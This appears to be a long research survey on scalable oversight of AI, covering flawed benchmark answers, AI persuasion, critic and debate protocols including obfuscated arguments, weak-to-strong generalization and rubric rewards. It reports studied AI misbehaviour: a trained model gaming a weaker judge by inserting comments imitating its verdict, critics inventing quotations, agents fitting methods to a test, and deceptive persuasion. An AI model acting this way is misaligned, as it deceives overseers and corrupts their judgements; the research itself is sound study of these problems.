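If every paper has a correct decision, one of the committees was wrong about each of those 203 papers, and the average error rate was at least 11.5%. But many papers may have no correct decision, because reviewers weigh novelty and importance as well as correctness. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that disagreement fell to 16% when they allowed for papers that a committee had marked as borderline.

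Some of the disagreement was about plain errors. The organisers rejected four papers over flaws they considered fatal, even though one committee had accepted them. The committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers.

The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalyzed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, they estimated that half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere.

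Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. That seems broadly right, although accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation between scores and citations harder to detect, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal, since two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly without judging quality.

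### Wrong answers in an expert exam

Exam questions are supposed to have one right answer, unlike questions about a paper's importance, on which opinions can reasonably differ. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, written by specialists to measure the most capable AI models. Later that year FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of them had answers that the published literature showed to be incorrect or misleading.

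One cause was that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues' own estimate of how often experts disagreed with the official answers was lower, at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those subjects rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so part of the gap between the two estimates depends on how many experts have to object.

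The way the makers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They screened out questions that leading models could already answer, but a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. The screening can therefore raise the share of faulty questions even if nobody is especially careless. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The screening then keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 of the faulty ones, so about 21% of the remaining questions are faulty.

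*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger audit that covered the whole exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final round of expert review. The reviewers approved 668 questions as they stood and revised 1,143 (46%). Some revisions changed only wording or format, so not every revised question had a wrong official answer. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence, which could have pulled the official answers towards the answers models tend to give.

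The other 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain after this work, even though they were short and specialists had written them to have definite answers. The experts could not agree on some of them. Others required specialist knowledge that the team lacked, or depended on unstated assumptions.

### Whether explanations help

An AI system's explanation of its answer can persuade a human judge without giving the judge a way to check the answer, so explanations may not make judging easier.

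*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions while either a person or a language model tried to talk them into a particular answer. Truthful persuasion made their answers more accurate, and deceptive persuasion made them less accurate. The odds of successful persuasion were 1.54 times as high for the model as for a human when arguing for the truth, and 1.64 times as high when arguing for a falsehood. Multiplying the odds by 1.64 would raise a 60% success rate to 71%.

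Explanations can therefore improve a judge's accuracy without improving the judge's ability to verify answers. Suppose a judge working alone gets 60% of questions right, but after reading an AI system's explanations accepts 80% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 74%. If the system is right half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. In both cases the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (s = f), so the judge's approval carries no information about whether an answer is right. Accepting every answer from the first system, without a judge, would give 90% accuracy.

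Real judges seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people work on three tasks with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's recommendations helped, but adding explanations did not help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

The evidence on judges' confidence is weaker. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, judges approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model's training. The programmers mostly reported no more than 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a hard program. Wen and colleagues advise caution with these figures because their payment scheme discouraged people from admitting they were unsure.

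Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI assistant. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easy to check against the maze, and when they stood to earn more by being right. A route marked on a maze is a certificate, because anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. Critics and debaters are meant to give judges a similar way to check answers to harder questions, by pointing to the exact place where an answer goes wrong.

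## Critics, debate and errors that cannot be located

A mathematician can often check one disputed step of a 50-page proof in an afternoon, even if checking the whole proof would take more than a month. If a critic objects that the lemma on page 31 fails for n = 4, the mathematician only has to read the lemma and work out that case. Several proposals for supervising AI build on this. Other AI systems search for errors, and a person makes a few small judgements instead of one that is too large for them, such as whether the whole proof is right.

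### Witnesses of error

A *witness of error* is a specific piece of evidence that an answer is wrong, which a verifier can confirm by reading only a small part of the answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, list counterexamples, failing test cases, algebra slips and internal contradictions as examples. A witness is a certificate for the claim that an answer is wrong. Some wrong answers have no witness. For instance, if someone wrongly claims that a number with some property exists but doesn't name one, no single example can refute the claim.

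Marro and colleagues used witnesses to build a mathematics benchmark that has no answer key. Eight AI models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 fields of mathematics. The other seven models looked for faults in the question and in its author's answer, and a single confirmed fault removed the question. Those seven then answered the remaining questions, and each question's author either accepted an answer or challenged it with a witness. The two models could argue about the objection for up to five turns each. Models outside the dispute then voted on it, and if they were not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. The human work took about 90 hours.

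A critic could also object that an answer skipped too much for anyone to check it in reasonable time. If the judges agreed, the answer lost. This rule applies the idea that a verifier may reject whatever it cannot follow.

The resulting ranking of the models agreed well with their scores on ordinary mathematics competitions. It also barely changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight, replaced the humans as judge. These results are encouraging, but a ranking can be accurate even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong, and nobody had trained these models to fool the judge.

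Marro and colleagues state that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. If the judges never uphold a bad objection, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers for which no critic finds a witness. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. If critics find a witness for 90% of those, 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones survive, so about 98% of the survivors are right. If the errors are subtle and critics find only 10% of them, 18 wrong answers survive and the figure drops to 82%, compared with 80% without critics.

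Marro and colleagues searched the benchmark for surviving answers to the same question that could not both be right, and found 160 such pairs among 3,779. Each pair contains at least one error that the critics missed. The rate of such contradictions was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves as models do. They may be right, but two strong models can also make the same mistake, which this test would not catch.

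### Critics that help a judge

In 2022, OpenAI researchers showed that criticism written by language models helped people find flaws in summaries. A 2024 follow-up showed the same for code. In both cases the critics sometimes invented problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models grow.

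A critic is useful only if the judge does better with it than alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

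The critic helped in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. With Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer and critic and Opus 4.5 as judge, it raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, by 15.7 points. Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad answers. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its false rejection rate hardly changed.

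Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just noting it. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation fits the idea of the critic as a witness, since an objection that the judge doesn't check is only a second opinion.

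Letting the two sides answer each other added nothing in this experiment. A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit.

### Debate between two systems

A critic can invent flaws, so one remedy is to let the other side reply. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a zero-sum debate in which two copies of an AI system defend opposite answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train the system by having it debate itself many times, hoping that the truth is easier to defend than a lie and that honesty therefore becomes the winning strategy.

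The case for debate rests on a comparison with PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with limited memory (no more than some fixed power of the question's size), however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

A typical example is whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, 20 by each side. "Yes" means that White has a first move such that, whatever Black replies, White has a second move such that, whatever Black replies, and so on to the end. If Black has ten possible replies each time, a written proof has to cover 10²⁰ games. But two debaters can play a single game, one as White and the other as Black, and the judge can read its 40 moves to see who won. If White can force a win, a debater who plays White without error will beat any opponent, and if White can't, a debater who plays Black without error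 will prevent it.

The example also shows why the theorem assumes optimal play. If the debater with the winning position blunders, the judge reads a legal game and reaches the wrong conclusion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE when both debaters play perfectly, but perfect play may require far more computing power than any real system has.

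Later work has reduced the judge's share of the work further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (ones and zeros) a judge has to read. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with a million elementary logical steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that give the step's location, then its result and two inputs, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. That makes 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds one more.

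Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of cross-examination covers everything debate can decide efficiently. The judge needs to read at most a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. This saves a great deal of human time, but the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the saving depends on Bob finding the faulty step.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

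Early experiments tested judges on a story that only the debaters could see. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. The figure was 74% in *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

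In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or a debate, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Later that year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates also made judges more accurate.

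These gains depended partly on hiding the story from the judge, because debaters could then quote passages the judge could not otherwise see. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let weak AI judges see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

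A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For the same gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

The largest recent experiment with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Judges picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments involved 507 human judges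 in total, and each saw only one debate.

Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Those judges also started below 50%, so some of the improvement may reflect bad luck in their initial answers. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not close to significant (p = 1.0).

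Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite significant. Panels of several AI judges did no better. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer switched more often than a judge who alone had the wrong one. Among people, weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

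Weak judges may struggle with debate partly because it is adversarial. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Capable judges can apparently learn something from a well-argued debate that weak judges can't.

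### Training through debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, where a method that helps a judge at first may fail once the generator learns what the judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition mathematics. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged them and supplied the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

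Without a critic, the model soon learned to persuade the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that imitated the judge's own verdict. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and rewards rose while accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, with a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The small difference in peaks matters less than the fact that accuracy then held steady instead of falling, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

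In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether the solution was right or wrong. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage, so rebuttals can be useful during training even though Elasky and colleagues found no use for them in single debates.

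Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a similar result without any training. For each problem, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the solution the judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for high ratings lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made no clear difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

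This evidence is better than anything available in 2024, but all of it comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, where a critic can usually point to a definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when there is no definite mistake to point to.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has a deeper problem that does not depend on the judge's weaknesses. In 2020, after many trial debates between people, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

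In one example, a 617-digit number N is the product of two large primes, and neither debater can factor it. One debater, Alice, falsely claims that N is prime. If N were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than √N, so she divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. If all 1,000 claims were true, N would be prime, but only 999 are true, and the claim about the range containing N's smaller prime factor is false.

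Bob can prove that Alice is wrong by using Fermat's little theorem, which says that if N is prime, 2 to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For the contest number 8051, the remainder of 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ is 2274, so 8051 is not prime, but the calculation gives no clue to its factors, 83 and 97. A computer can run the same test on a 617-digit number in about 2,000 rounds of squaring. Bob runs the test and gets a remainder other than 1, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false.

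But he doesn't know which one. A quick way to find the false claim would also be a quick way to factor N, because Bob could split that claim's range into 1,000 smaller ranges, use the same method on those, and have the factor after about 100 rounds. He can only challenge a range at random, with one chance in 1,000 of picking the right one. Even if he does, the range still contains about 10³⁰⁵ numbers, far too many for the judge to check, so Alice divides it into 1,000 again. Bob's chance of being right twice is one in a million.

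The judge sees Alice defend every claim that Bob challenges. Bob can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but Alice can say the same about his proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano use this example to show the structure of the problem. They don't think it would defeat a real debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that his own proof is easy to check and that searching for factors is hard.

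Their practical cases came from physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters could build a tree of plausible claims in which the error might be anywhere, so finding it meant examining every claim. Honest arguments looked much the same. Even partly worked-out examples ran to 20 or 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

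Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a debater who doesn't know whether the statements are true can't tell which claim is false.

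Wentworth and his critics disagreed about flaws that someone has already pointed out. The flaw in Alice's argument would be easy to confirm with one division, but nobody can locate it.

A judge who trusts long arguments in which nobody has found a flaw will let obfuscated arguments through, while a judge who distrusts them will reject many true conclusions that have only long arguments behind them. Barnes and Christiano express the loss in terms of complexity classes. Debate reaches PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but only MA if they can do a realistic amount of computing. MA is roughly NP with a verifier that may use random numbers. In practice, the debaters then have to be able to write out the whole argument and find any flaw in it, so debate reaches little further than ordinary certificates.

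The researchers could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, but they could fix most of the other problems in their trial debates. Dishonest debaters were evasive, for example, or shifted the meaning of a word between rounds. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has no record of what was said afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

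### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives a guarantee that holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it would take to work out the answer, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The task is to find the relevant studies, drop any with clearly flawed methods, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgement, and there may be hundreds of studies. Alice does the whole task and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge examines only that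 step, asks the expert at most one question, and declares Alice the winner if the step is correct.

Bob can always find a false step because he can redo each step and compare the results. In the full version, Alice predicts probabilities instead of definite answers, since experts don't always give the same answer to the same question.

The guarantee requires that the task break down into steps a person could judge, and that Alice can write them all out. A trained model may instead reach an answer in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The complete transcript would then be a million steps long. Alice could write far less by giving only her own 1,000 steps and expanding the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But Bob would have to choose that step before any had been expanded, and in an obfuscated argument he can't tell which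 step is wrong.

One idea for getting around this is for Bob to test a fresh copy of Alice on a problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask the copy whether the product has a factor in a given range. If the copy claims to know that it has none, Bob reveals the factor and shows that the copy was bluffing. This works because it is easy to make new factoring problems with known answers, which is not true of some other kinds of problem. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input whose output is all zeros takes an enormous search, and making up such a puzzle with a known solution is just as hard. A commenter pointed out that the copy could also reply "I don't know". Irving agreed that the protocol would then need some assurance that the two problems are equally difficult,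 which nobody knew how to give.

### Prover–estimator debate

A year later, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) changed Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the false claim. The *prover*, Alice, breaks her conclusion into smaller claims. The *estimator*, Bob, gives the probability that each claim is true, assuming that the ones before it are. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that claim down in the same way, and the debate continues from there.

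In each round the judge decides only whether Bob's new probabilities fit the probability he gave for the larger claim. In the last round the judge rules directly on a claim small enough to assess. Alice wins points when Bob's error lies in the direction she named and loses points when it doesn't. Each round counts for more than all the earlier ones combined.

Bob can now answer the claims about N honestly. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 ranges, he gives the first claim a probability of 999/1000. If that claim is true, the factor is in one of the other 999 ranges, so he gives the second claim 998/999, and so on. He gives the last claim zero, because if all the others are true, the factor must be in the last range. The probability that every claim is true is the product of these numbers, which is zero. Bob has consistently denied that N is prime without saying where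 the factor is. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't expect to gain by disputing any of his figures.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) formalizes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. When Alice argues for something false, Bob can hold her expected score close to zero using about as much computation as she does. When she tells the truth and has a suitable argument, she can guarantee herself a positive score, so honesty is her best strategy.

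A suitable argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and Bob is dishonest. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the probability that they all hold is only 37%. He can therefore cast doubt on the theorem while being wrong by just a tenth of a percentage point about each step, which leaves Alice no large error to attack. Arguments built on many independent pieces of evidence avoid this problem, because a tiny doubt about each piece barely affects a conclusion that needs only most of them. But step-by-step proofs, the usual way to establish results in mathematics, are not stable in their ordinary form.

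In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Elizabeth Barnes praised the technical work but objected that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and the new protocol still gives up on long honest arguments that are not stable. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, replied that many people had seen obfuscation as a threat to safety and that the result ought to change their minds.

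Barnes is right about the original examples. The protocol offers a useful, principled way to stop rewarding obfuscated arguments, but it also produces false rejections at a rate nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that the result does not settle whether most important questions have stable arguments.

The guarantee also assumes that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. This is roughly true if they are two copies of one model, but not if Bob is a weaker model estimating for a stronger Alice, since she may know exactly where she hid the flaw. Another commenter asked what happens if human judges share a systematic bias, and Irving conceded that this could break the scheme before training begins.

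The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter model play prover and estimator on a reading test, while larger models judged the final claims. The models did not learn to reason truthfully, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not just the model's size. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model that small struggles to break a question down sensibly or give meaningful probabilities.

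Some knowledge may be impossible to check with any version of debate. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems can correctly sense that one approach will get messy without being able to give reasons that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano expect AI models to learn many things of this kind from patterns in their training data. They conclude that people making decisions based on such knowledge will need either a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or grounds for trusting what the model has learned.

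## Trusting the producer when the product cannot be checked

Patients can seldom check a diagnosis, so they trust a doctor on other grounds. The doctor has passed exams whose answers the examiners knew, senior colleagues have rated his or her work, and earlier patients have mostly recovered. Patients also assume the doctor tells them what he or she thinks. Researchers have looked for similar grounds for trusting an AI system when nobody can check its answers.

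### Learning from a weaker teacher

For AI, the counterpart of the exams is to train a model on tasks that people can check, in the hope that what it learns carries over to tasks they can't. Nobody can test this directly, because grading the test would require the answers that people don't have. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor.

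They trained the small model, the teacher, on questions with known answers and had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those faulty labels. Another copy of the large model learned from the correct labels, to show how well the student could have done. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

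If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would score 0.

When GPT-4 was taught by a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two models on standard language tests, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

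A student can beat its teacher when the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong at random. The truth matches 800 of those labels and no simple rule fits them better, so a student that already understands the subject well will tend to learn the truth. But if the teacher instead mislabels exactly the 200 statements that are about medicine, the rule "tell the truth, except about medicine, where you say the opposite" fits all 1,000 labels. Human misconceptions are more like these systematic mistakes than like random ones.

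Burns and colleagues add two reasons why their set-up may be too easy. Models learn a lot about people from their training text, so a future model may imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training text also contained many human-level answers, whereas knowledge that no human has would be harder to draw out.

Later work supports the idea that the weak teacher draws out what the student already knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of language models saved during their initial training on text. The effect was missing at first and appeared fairly abruptly once a model had learned enough. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the student improves up to a limit set by the teacher's bias. More labels don't remove that limit and can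 do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the teacher labelled more examples.

One remedy is to discard bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that uses the teacher's internal state to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. A student trained only on the labels predicted to be right does nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. The predictor also works on somewhat different questions from the same domain, but those questions also have known answers.

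In April 2026 Anthropic reported the highest PGR so far, achieved by AI agents looking for better methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a test based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. Both models were small. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

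The agents' methods did not all carry over to new problems. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. When the researchers applied another of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that a nearly complete recovery is possible on one dataset, but weak evidence that anyone has a general method. Every team in this line of work also measured its progress against correct answers it had kept, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

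### From easy questions to open-ended ones

Another option is to avoid the faulty labels by training only on easy questions, which people can label correctly. Early results were encouraging. In Hase's *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (2024), a model trained on third-grade science questions scored almost as well on college-level questions as one trained on college-level questions.

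Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got less encouraging results with a finer measure of difficulty. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less the further the tested level was from the training level, and some models ended up worse than before training.

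The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade and other human measures had little to do with what the models found difficult. A set of third-grade questions may therefore include many that are hard for a model, which would help explain why training on them works so well. That is fairly good news for human supervisors, who need training on questions people can check to carry over to questions they can't, whichever ones the model finds hard. But the college questions in Hase's test also had known answers and resembled the easy ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that with most training methods, models could apply what they learned on short planning problems to longer ones of the same form, but had more trouble when the same procedure appeared in a different form.

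Research questions differ from exam questions in form as well as difficulty. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and that AI has improved quickly on those tasks. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is the pair of agent-written machine-learning papers that expert reviewers rejected.

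This kind of gap is to be expected from current training. Developers can reward a model millions of times for correct proofs and working programs because a computer can grade them, but they have no automatic way to grade a research agenda. Two rejected papers can't show that the gap is growing, since that takes comparable measurements at different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests as models improve, which should show whether it is.

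The key question is how much skill transfers. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if training on games, code and simulations began to carry over to areas where data are hard to collect. Narayanan agreed that this was what people should watch for. But even if skills transfer well, it would still be unclear how far to trust the model, because a model that gets better at research may also get better at making weak research look sound.

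### Rewarding approximate judgements

Senior doctors rate a trainee's work even though they cannot prove that each decision was right, and developers can reward a model similarly. They write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria such as "the story has a clear plot", and a second model scores each answer against it. As with training on human approval, the model being trained soon learns what the scorer misses. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short fiction under a fixed rubric. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its stories were not consistently better than the original model's when the two were compared.

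Their alternative relies on models being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. To confirm this, they had a model write several stories for the same prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. The chosen story was better, on average, than a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

In training, the model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time, which takes 28 comparisons per criterion. Each story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria each earlier one counts for 1/8.

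They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion alone. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Changing the target at that point captures most of the benefit before the model starts to exploit the criterion. With a fixed rubric, the gains stopped within a few hundred steps, while the new method was still improving the stories after 1,000 steps.

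Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story 70.5% of the time. The method also worked for health advice, raising the model's score on the HealthBench benchmark by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. On the part of the benchmark whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the method raised the score by 25.4% and the fixed rubric raised it by 7.5%.

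The size of the improvement depends on who measures it and how. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared stories in pairs, it chose the trained model's story 59.2% of the time. When it scored stories against a rubric, it gave the trained model's 40.0 points out of 100 and the original model's 40.8.

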